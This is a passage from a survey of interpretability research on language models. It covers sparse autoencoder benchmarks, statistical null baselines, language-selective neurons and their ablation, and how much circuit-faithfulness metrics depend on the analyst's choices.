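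### Detecting and steering concepts

If an SAE finds the concepts a model works with, it should help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on probing in four difficult situations, where one might expect a ready-made dictionary of concepts to help most: little training data, very few examples of one class, wrong labels, and new inputs that differ from the training data. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that SAE probes seemed to have an advantage when they combined information from a whole text, but the advantage shrank once the comparison included ordinary probes that did the same.

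*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In concept detection, a method must recognise texts that contain a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In steering, it must make the model bring the concept into its answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is their harmonic mean.

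| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
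| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat the labelled SAE features on both tasks, and even counting words was much better than those features at detection.

The table also shows that a method can do well on selectivity and poorly on control. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering.

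Wu and colleagues attributed part of the SAEs' poor result to their automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation by labelling features in Gemma 2 9B from human data. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several forums but was still worse than prompting.

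This is good evidence that poor labels hid some of what SAE features can do, but weaker evidence that SAEs rival LoRA. The LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts, and prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected the best-matching features, whereas AxBench used a random sample.

In a separate study, Lamsiyah and colleagues compared ways to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. They report that difference in means scored 84.5 on the ordinary activations and 42.3 on SAE features. The two tests used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap. Korznikov and colleagues also cite a 2025 Google DeepMind report among the negative results on practical tasks.

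### Whether two SAEs find the same features

Even a useful feature might reflect only one of many possible ways to divide up the activations. In the example above, an SAE with only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would describe (3, 4) as two active features. If (0.6, 0.8) were added to the dictionary, the SAE could describe the same activation as one. Both descriptions are exact, so the number of concepts in the activation depends on the size of the dictionary.

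*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if separate training runs with unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same directions and feature activations, apart from their order and sign. Current SAEs don't offer this guarantee, and the same SAE trained twice on the same data might find different concepts. Korznikov and colleagues cite two 2025 papers whose titles state similar conclusions: *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, by Paulo and Belrose, and *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues.

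Differences between SAEs matter most for claims that a model "has" a certain set of concepts. If one SAE has a feature for Paris and another splits Paris between a feature for France and one for capital cities, neither set of features is a list of the model's own parts. A researcher who only wants to detect mentions of Paris can use either SAE.

### What SAEs are good for

Most of the methods that beat SAEs in AxBench need someone to name the concept first. A researcher can't compute a difference in means for a concept nobody has thought of. An SAE gives tens of thousands of candidate features without any labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, accept this use of SAEs for exploration even where supervised probes predict a known concept better. Each candidate feature is a hypothesis, and the SAE's poor average score matters less if researchers then test each promising feature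 separately.

Such a test should change the feature and check for the effect that its description predicts. The obvious method, replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction, has a flaw, because it also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping that remainder:

edited activation = original activation + (new feature value − old feature value) × feature direction

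If the feature's value stays the same, the activation does too, and any change in the output comes from the edit. They also recommend comparing the edit with others of the same size and measuring unintended effects.

Some features pass tests of this kind. In Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment, steering with a feature usually made the model write about the topic on its label. They had chosen features partly by a score that predicts how well a feature steers the model, but dropping that score made little difference. Labels based on responses alone therefore often predicted the effect of steering, though the features were still the best matches from a large set. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which SAEs gave the best available trade-off for stopping a model from using regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, in its code.

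Better training could also solve some of the problems. When all the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 out of 3,200. However, TopK needs the right number of active features, which nobody knows for a real language model. In another artificial experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% with 20 active features to 23.4% with 50.

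Researchers also need scores that reliably distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited a standard set of these scores. When the test removed 500 features, two scores that measure how precisely removing features affects a probe got worse as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin then trained four similar variants of one design three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between the variants by clearly more than chance, and on several scores a different variant won in each round of training. The most reliable score of SAE quality came from probing on 113 datasets, a test based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues. Small improvements reported from a single training run are therefore weak evidence that a new design is better.

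### Ordinary neurons as the baseline

Researchers often justify SAEs by arguing that a model's own neurons are too tangled to give a compact explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) tested this claim on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", they ranked components by their estimated effect on the choice between a singular and plural verb. They kept the highest-ranked components as a circuit and set the others to their mean activation.

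Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations of individual neurons instead, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. SAE features still had a slight advantage, but it disappeared when the researchers stopped using integrated gradients to rank units and switched to a method that treats the network as linear around each input. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them eliminated almost all of that behaviour.

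The result removes one of the main reasons to prefer SAE features for this kind of work, although the sentences were simple templates and a compact circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so using them leaves no reconstruction error to explain. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for steps such as mapping the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

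### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard software found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The error came from running many statistical tests. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate will pick out about 500 of 10,000 by chance. One standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it from 0.05 to 0.000005.

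*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness, and lists the random-network results for saliency maps and SAEs among its examples. It also adds a small example of its own, in which several activation patterns in a BERT model with random weights correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict the sentiment better than chance.

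The correlations are false positives, like those in the dead salmon study, and according to the paper, a correction for multiple tests should remove them. The probe, however, really does predict sentiment better than guessing, because random weights preserve information about the words, and the words reveal the sentiment. To test a claim about what BERT learned, researchers should therefore compare the probe's results with those of the same probe on random networks, rather than with guessing.

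Suppose a probe is 85% accurate on a trained model and between 78% and 82% accurate on 19 random copies. If training made no difference, the trained model would rank first by chance one time in 20, so this result is some evidence that training matters. But the gain is only 3 to 7 points over the random copies, compared with 35 points over guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a formal test of this kind removes some false discoveries in probing and substantially reduces the size of others.

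More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. They would then report its uncertainty and test it against a null hypothesis, a specific account of how the result could arise without the claimed mechanism. A fully random network is only one possible null. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to test whether that block matters, or use a partly trained copy to find when in training the result appears.

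The result can depend on which random network is used as a control. Heap and colleagues found that networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained models more closely than networks with their original starting weights did, possibly because redrawing preserved the size of the trained weights. A researcher who used only the starting weights as a control would have seen a larger effect of training.

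Beating a null also doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. The paper distinguishes two reasons why several explanations might fit. Recordings may be compatible with many explanations, in which case researchers can narrow them down by restricting the form an explanation can take. Or the network may contain several components that can each produce the behaviour on their own, in which case researchers need more targeted interventions. For example, Yavuz's separate subsets of neurons that each flip the same answer would all beat the random-neuron control.

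## Selective neurons in language models

Researchers are again looking for selective neurons, now in large language models, where they search for neurons selective for languages, concepts, numbers and kinds of reasoning. In image networks, class selectivity was a poor guide to how much a unit mattered overall. Language models could be different because they do many unrelated tasks. Neurons for Chinese and neurons for arithmetic might be separate in a way that neurons for cats and dogs are not. Most of the newer studies also ablate the neurons they select, which shows in which cases selectivity predicts an effect.

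### Neurons for a language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. It measures how unevenly a neuron divides its activity between languages:

1. Run text in each language through the model, and record the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero.
2. Divide each share by the sum of all the shares, so that the results add up to 1.
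3. Compute the entropy of the results, −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), which is low when one or two languages account for most of the total.

Suppose a neuron is active on 64% of Chinese tokens, 8% of English tokens and 8% of Vietnamese tokens. The shares add up to 80%, so step 2 gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, LAPE is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.64. A neuron equally active in all three languages scores 1.10, the maximum, and one active in only one language scores 0.

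Step 2 discards the neuron's overall level of activity. A neuron that is active on 0.64%, 0.08% and 0.08% of tokens also scores 0.64, although it is rarely active. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a minimum activation probability. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), this minimum is usually the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, and researchers usually keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that the results depend heavily on these thresholds.

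A low score also doesn't mean that a neuron is specific to one language. A neuron that is equally active for Chinese and Vietnamese and never active for English scores 0.69, barely higher than the neuron in the example. LAPE doesn't identify what the neuron responds to, either. A "Chinese neuron" might respond to Chinese characters rather than to the language itself, which would fit the title of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026).

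The LAPE calculation doesn't use the model's output, so it measures only response selectivity. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) report in *Decodable but Not Detachable* that Tang and colleagues also switched off the neurons they had identified and found worse performance in the matching language, though perplexity (a measure of prediction error) changed by less than one unit.

### A test of language-specific damage

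In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) repeated the ablation in LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model. They set the LAPE neurons for English, Chinese and Vietnamese to zero and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language. For comparison, they ablated equal numbers of random neurons and of neurons chosen by their own method, CRANE. CRANE traces the output score backwards through the network to estimate each neuron's contribution. It selects neurons whose contributions are concentrated in relatively few inputs for one language but not for the others.

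Le and Li also designed the score for the comparison, LangSpec-F1:

precision = fall in the target language / (fall in the target language + largest fall in another language)

recall = fall in the target language / original accuracy in the target language

LangSpec-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a rise in accuracy after ablation counts as a fall of zero. For example, when Le and Li ablated CRANE's Vietnamese neurons, accuracy fell by 14.9 points in Vietnamese, from 37.2% to 22.3%, and by 10.6 points in English. Precision is therefore 14.9 / (14.9 + 10.6) = 0.58, recall is 14.9 / 37.2 = 0.40, and LangSpec-F1 is 0.47.

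| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by LAPE | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Chosen by CRANE | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Ablating the LAPE neurons barely changed accuracy, which went from 45.79% to 45.76% in English and rose by about a point in Vietnamese. Ablating random neurons did more harm in all three languages. In this model, a neuron's selectivity for a language did not indicate that the model relied on it for that language.

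The results support CRANE less strongly, because the score rewards general damage. An ablation that cut accuracy in every language from 40% to 20% would have precision and recall of 0.5, so it would score 0.5, higher than any set of neurons in the table. Ablating CRANE's English neurons lowered accuracy by 11.0 points in English but also by 9.1 in Vietnamese, and its Chinese neurons scored below random ones. In a separate test of open-ended writing, random neurons scored 0.44 for English.

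Accuracy on the multiple-choice tests also had little room to fall. The intact model answered only 34.7% of the Chinese questions correctly, and guessing among four options gives 25%.

### Neurons that pass two criteria

LAPE records only whether a neuron's activation is above zero. If the activation is always positive but much stronger for French, every language has the same activation probability and LAPE can't detect the preference. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares a neuron's full distribution of activations in each language. It measures the overlap between two distributions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no values. A neuron counts as specific to French if its French distribution overlaps little with its distribution for any other language. In the two main models, between 63% and 72%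 of the English neurons found this way had a negative average activation on English text, so a count of positive activations would miss them.

The experiment replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and measured the rise in the model's loss. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text, averaged over seven languages.

| Selected by | Neurons | Rise in loss, matching language | Rise in loss, other languages | Ratio |
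|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 | 5 |
| Overlap only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 | 75 |
| Both | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 | 203 |

Neurons that met both criteria caused the most specific damage, but not the largest. The same was true in a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, where they raised the loss in the matching language by 0.331, compared with 0.707 for neurons selected by overlap alone. The exact ratios deserve little weight because their denominators are close to zero.

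Both criteria measure responses, so their agreement is only one kind of evidence. The causal evidence comes from the replacement experiment, which had a good control. Moving random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations had only about 1% of the effect, and it harmed all languages equally. If researchers measure response selectivity well, it can therefore identify neurons with a specific effect.

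Ablating the LAPE neurons also caused language-specific damage in this experiment, contrary to the CRANE result. On a reading test, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 2.75 points in the matching language and 0.07 points in the others. On school maths problems, accuracy fell by 6.96 and 0.88 points respectively. This experiment used a stronger model and more languages, and it replaced neuron activations with average values instead of zeros. Any of these changes could explain the different result, although the paper found that using average values did not disadvantage LAPE compared with using zeros. Ablating LAPE's English neurons had no measurable effect in either study.

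Chinese was an exception for every method. Almost no neurons were specific to Chinese, because 93.3% of the neurons associated with it were shared with another language, most often Japanese. Replacing the Chinese–Japanese group raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. A search for one set of neurons per language would have missed this group and made it seem that the model has no neurons for Chinese.

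### Localisers from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find the brain's language network with a localiser, which compares a person's brain activity while reading sentences with their activity while reading lists of made-up words. The network consists of the areas that respond more to the sentences. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) describes how AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same contrast to language models. They selected the neurons whose activations differed most significantly between sentences and non-words. These neurons predicted human brain activity better than random ones did, and setting them to zero made the models worse at language tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that the neurons were a language network.

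Hanna and colleagues object that outlier neurons, whose activations can be up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, could explain the damage from ablation. Suppose an ordinary neuron's activation rises from 0.5 on non-words to 1 on sentences, while an outlier's rises from 19 to 20. The outlier has the larger difference, although its activation changes by only about 5%. Setting an outlier to zero is also a drastic intervention, since merely storing such neurons' values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. The ablation might therefore harm language tasks because it harms performance on all tasks.

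The objection is plausible, but its evidence comes from earlier studies of outliers rather than a search for outliers among the selected neurons. It also applies most strongly to rankings by raw difference. A significance test compares a difference with its variability, so a neuron with large activations doesn't automatically rank first.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested localisers for two other abilities, theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe) and mathematics. They used 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The theory-of-mind localiser compared ten stories about a person who holds a false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph. The mathematical localiser compared hard sums with easy ones. They then set 1% of a model's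 units to zero, choosing the most activated, the least activated or random units.

Removing the most activated units did not do significantly more harm than both controls on any of the benchmarks. On a set of competition maths problems, removing the least activated units did significantly more harm than removing the most activated ones. Removing units from the mathematical localiser also harmed performance on all three theory-of-mind tests more than removing units from the theory-of-mind localiser did.

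These results are strong evidence against using these two localisers to find the units a model needs, but they don't show that inactive units are important. The units were outputs of whole transformer blocks, which can be negative, so some of the "least activated" units may have had large negative values. Setting those to zero would be a big change. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that broader sets of stories and problems might work better, since their mathematical localiser used only addition and subtraction.

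### An audit of 17 models

Most claims about selective neurons come from one or a few models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, repeated several kinds of experiment in 17 models from five families, with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. One experiment looked for neurons that respond to a concept such as Paris, and scored them by d′. In its usual form, this is

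d′ = (average activation on the concept − average on other text) / standard deviation

In a representative model, the most selective neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the sentences used to choose them and about 2 on new sentences. If the two sets of activations follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between their averages is right 99.9% of the time when d′ is 6 and 84% of the time when it is 2. Choosing from so many neurons inflated the score on the original sentences, as in the 2011 search for face neurons. For several concepts, the score on new sentences was lower than the control scores for made-up concepts.

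Wu and colleagues also tested whether the neuron most selective for a concept could make the model write about it. Holding the neuron at a fixed value made the output worse without bringing in the concept. Adding a direction across the whole residual stream, found by difference in means, worked better. Llama 3.1 8B normally began a short story with a woman looking at her garden. With the Paris direction added at 0.2 times the size of the residual stream, she looked out at a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. At 0.35 times, the model only repeated "Paris" and "France".

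So the information that steers the model towards Paris seems to be spread over many units. The 2017 sentiment unit, which could change the tone of a whole review, may be unusual.

The choice of score affected the conclusions about numbers too. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how closely their activity followed a straight line as numbers increased, the activity of every top neuron rose or fell steadily. That ranking can't favour a neuron that responds most to, say, 18. When they allowed curved responses, such neurons made up as much as 43% of the top 30, depending on the model.

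### Double dissociation

Suppose ablating a set of neurons harms a model's Chinese but not its English. The neurons may be specific to Chinese, or Chinese may be more fragile, so that almost any damage affects it first. To rule out fragility, neuropsychologists also look for the opposite pattern. In this example, that would be a different set of neurons whose ablation harms English but not Chinese. The two patterns together are called a double dissociation.

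Wu and colleagues looked for a double dissociation by ranking neurons by their activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much each neuron matters to the prediction. They set the top neurons for each language to zero and measured the loss on 12 new sentences per language. Zeroing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but zeroing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five, so only those five had a full double dissociation.

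Every model passed a weaker test, which requires only that two differences add up to more than zero. The first is how much more ablating Chinese neurons harms Chinese than English, and the second is how much more ablating English neurons harms English than Chinese. In Llama 3.1 8B, the differences were 9.8 and −0.7, for a total of 9.1. The negative figure means that ablating the English neurons harmed Chinese slightly more than English, so a strong result for one language can make the total positive by itself.

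The result also depended on how the researchers chose the neurons. In nine models, they repeated the experiment with neurons ranked by the difference in activation between the languages. The Chinese and English effects were then each significant in seven models. Wu and colleagues say the asymmetry "flips", but with equal counts it seems to have disappeared. At least five of the nine models must have had both effects, so ranking by activation difference produced double dissociations at least as readily as ranking by estimated importance. With only 12 test sentences per language, the exact counts could easily change.

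### Evidence for separate modules

The strongest evidence that language models have specialised neurons comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), who tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks covered four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =".

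For each task, they estimated every MLP neuron's effect by attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. As in the earlier radar study, it multiplies the difference between a neuron's two activations by a gradient, here the gradient of the preference for the right answer. They kept the 0.1% of neurons with the largest positive effects, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. Then they gave the model a *different* task and replaced those neurons' activations with their values on that task's alternative prompt.

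| Neurons from a task in | Fall in accuracy, other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy, tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The result isn't circular, because the neurons weren't selected using the task that tested them. The pattern was similar in all six models. According to Han and colleagues, vocabulary alone doesn't explain it, because the much weaker GPT-2 separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

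The design could make the language neurons look more specialised than they are. "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =" have the same grammar, so a neuron that tracks grammar has nearly the same value on both. Swapping the values therefore has almost no effect, even if the model depends on the neuron to process the problem. However, Han and colleagues report similar results with mean and zero ablation, which do remove a constant contribution.

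The tasks within a domain are also quite similar. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template. Some of the damage within a domain may come from losing neurons for number agreement or for a prompt format, so the modules may be narrower than "language" or "physical reasoning". Han and colleagues found shared neurons across less similar tasks, such as maths and code, so near-duplicate tasks are unlikely to explain the whole result. But the match with the human brain is partly an assumption, because many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner.

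### Response or estimated effect

Han and colleagues chose their neurons by estimated causal effect, whereas Jamaa and colleagues chose theirs by response. This difference could explain why one study found neurons specialised for reasoning and the other didn't. Attribution patching still depends partly on response selectivity, because a neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero. The gradient removes neurons that respond to the difference between the prompts but have little influence on the answer. In the radar study, the gradient improved the choice of neurons, but choosing by the size of the activation change alone worked much better than choosing at random.

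Selecting neurons by their responses can work very well for some distinctions in language models. Armstrong and colleagues used the same response measure for two sets of categories in three models. One set was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and the other was four groups of school and university subjects, all in English. For each neuron, they computed each category's share of the neuron's total activity, which would be 25% if the neuron responded equally to all four.

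| | Languages and code | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60% | 0.65% to 1.14% | none of 939,008 |
| Average damage to the matching category, compared with other categories | at least 37 times as large | at most 2.4 times as large |

To measure the damage, they set the 2% of neurons with the strongest preference for a category to zero and subtracted the effect of ablating random neurons. The loss rose by an average of 1.82 to 3.37 nats on the matching language or code and hardly changed on the others. A probe could still identify the subject of a question with over 85% accuracy, so the activations contained that information without any strongly selective neurons.

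This experiment also weakens the outlier objection. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity, and the damage was still specific to each language. However, outliers might explain what AlKhamissi and colleagues found.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese and English text have few tokens in common, so training can adjust separate neurons for each, while biology and physics questions share most of their words. The team didn't test this explanation by training models on different data. Their results also show that a category's name can describe its neurons too narrowly. Ablating the code neurons lowered accuracy on maths word problems by 16 to 24 points more than ablating random neurons did, even though the problems were in ordinary English.

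One selection method also gave different results for different categories in much smaller models. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four models with up to 57 million parameters, not counting word vectors. They ablated neurons that responded selectively to a word's role in a sentence. Neurons for the time of an event mattered at every size, while neurons for the agent (the person or thing that acts) mattered in the smaller models but interfered with the task in the larger ones.

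Choosing components by estimated effect doesn't guarantee distinct modules either. Hanna and colleagues used a related method to find circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the total number found in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.15 between pairs of grammar or vocabulary tasks, and 0.11 between one of those tasks and a different kind of task, such as recalling a fact. By this measure, the models had no language module shared across the grammar and vocabulary tasks.

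A different measure gave more support to Han and colleagues. When Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task, circuits for grammar and vocabulary tasks recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on each other's tasks. Across the divide, the medians were 1% and 5%. These circuits were much less selective than Han and colleagues' sets of neurons, because each had to reproduce at least 85% of the model's performance on its own task. The top 0.1% of neurons may be specialised even if the rest of the mechanism is shared. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studies much smaller groups, of seven to nine neurons, for behaviours such as adding a plural "s".

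How researchers choose neurons therefore explains at most part of the contrast. Choosing by response often works for languages, which differ in almost every word. The only clear success so far for kinds of reasoning came from Han and colleagues, who chose neurons by estimated effect, but they also used closely matched prompts, individual MLP neurons and, on average, larger models. Jamaa and colleagues compared a handful of stories and looked at the outputs of whole blocks. Ranking Han and colleagues' neurons by activation difference alone, with the same prompts and ablations, would show how much of their result depends on the gradient.

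## How circuit findings depend on the analyst's choices, and how papers word them

Researchers usually defend a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when run on its own. For example, when Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside their name circuit in GPT-2 small, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the ablation as well as on the circuit.

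### Faithfulness scores and the tests behind them

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation test of a circuit. One is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes the input to every later component, while ablating an edge, as in path patching, changes the input to only one. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

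They then tested the name circuit again with different choices:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores.
- Using activations from another prompt instead of averages gave lower scores, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies gave lower scores.
- Computing the averages from more prompts gave higher scores.

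Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, where the circuit preferred the wrong name. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the test that best fits their hypothesis. The median score on that test was well over 100%, which means that the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Something outside the circuit must therefore normally weaken that preference.

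A circuit's score also depends on whether the analyst averages across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 3. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 300%, which average 175%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by computing the percentages first.

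Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that these outliers are mostly harmless. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the model's, so it becomes extreme when the model's effect is small. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%, although neither difference is unusual. This explains the outliers well, but it is less clear that it explains the ordinary prompts, where the middle half of the scores could still span up to 50 percentage points.

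Even when a model's workings are known, which edges belong in its circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers that researchers compile from a written program instead of training. One of them reports, at each position, what share of the characters so far are an "x". One edge in this model carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with the identical value from another input, so the edge can be left out. An earlier study treated the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer and concluded that three automatic search methods failed to recover it fully. All three methods were based on resampling, and they recovered the resampling circuit perfectly.

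The edge is like unit B in the three-unit network, which always had the value 4. It counts as part of the mechanism only if supplying a constant is part of the task. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the name circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for those who take it for granted that the model outputs a name.

Some of the disagreement between tests is therefore legitimate, because the tests measure different things. A circuit for naming an athlete's sport is an extreme case. When the replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport, the circuit never gave the right answer, because the replacements carried evidence for a wrong one. Mean ablation gave a very different result. But the order of averaging also changed the score, even though it doesn't correspond to any difference in the task.

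### Counting every explanation of a small network

Even a perfect score would not show that a circuit is the right explanation if many circuits could achieve it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked for this by training networks so small that they could enumerate the possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

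They first ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if we count everything above 0.25 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 0.75. Both readings fit the activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

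Researchers can also start from an algorithm and search for it in the network. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and 56 such formulas fit within the depth limit. Méloux and colleagues tested two of them by looking for groups of neurons that matched each formula's steps. They required that swapping a step's value in the network always had the same effect as swapping it in the formula. Both passed, with 159 placements in total.

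As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four gates.

These counts exaggerate how much the explanations differ. A circuit that works may still work with one more connection added, and the enumeration counts both versions. But the two algorithms for XOR are different accounts of what the network computes, and both met a strict causal standard.

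We know less about how far the result extends to language models, because nobody can enumerate their circuits. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that the problem might disappear in large models trained on varied data, but argue that someone would have to show why.

### New samples and new wordings

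Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether a search finds the same circuit when the data or settings change, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 100 datasets by sampling from the original prompts with replacement and repeated the whole search on each. They also paraphrased prompts and changed settings such as whether to combine scores by mean or median. Nearly all of these changes produced very different circuits.

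Part of the instability comes from the model. Each edge's effect still varied greatly from prompt to prompt when it was measured exactly, without the usual approximations. An edge's importance is therefore an average of widely varying effects, and if a search keeps only the top-ranked edges, a small shift in that average can produce a different circuit.

Better methods can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG, a standard search method, changes the input in steps from a corrupted prompt to a clean one and averages an edge's gradient over the steps. CEAP, from Wu and colleagues, weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. Suppose an activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps, when its gradient is 10, and rises to 1 during the second, when its gradient is 1. EAP-IG gives a score of (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5, even though the activation wasn't changing when the gradient was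 high. CEAP gives 10 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Across several models and tasks, circuits found from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more.

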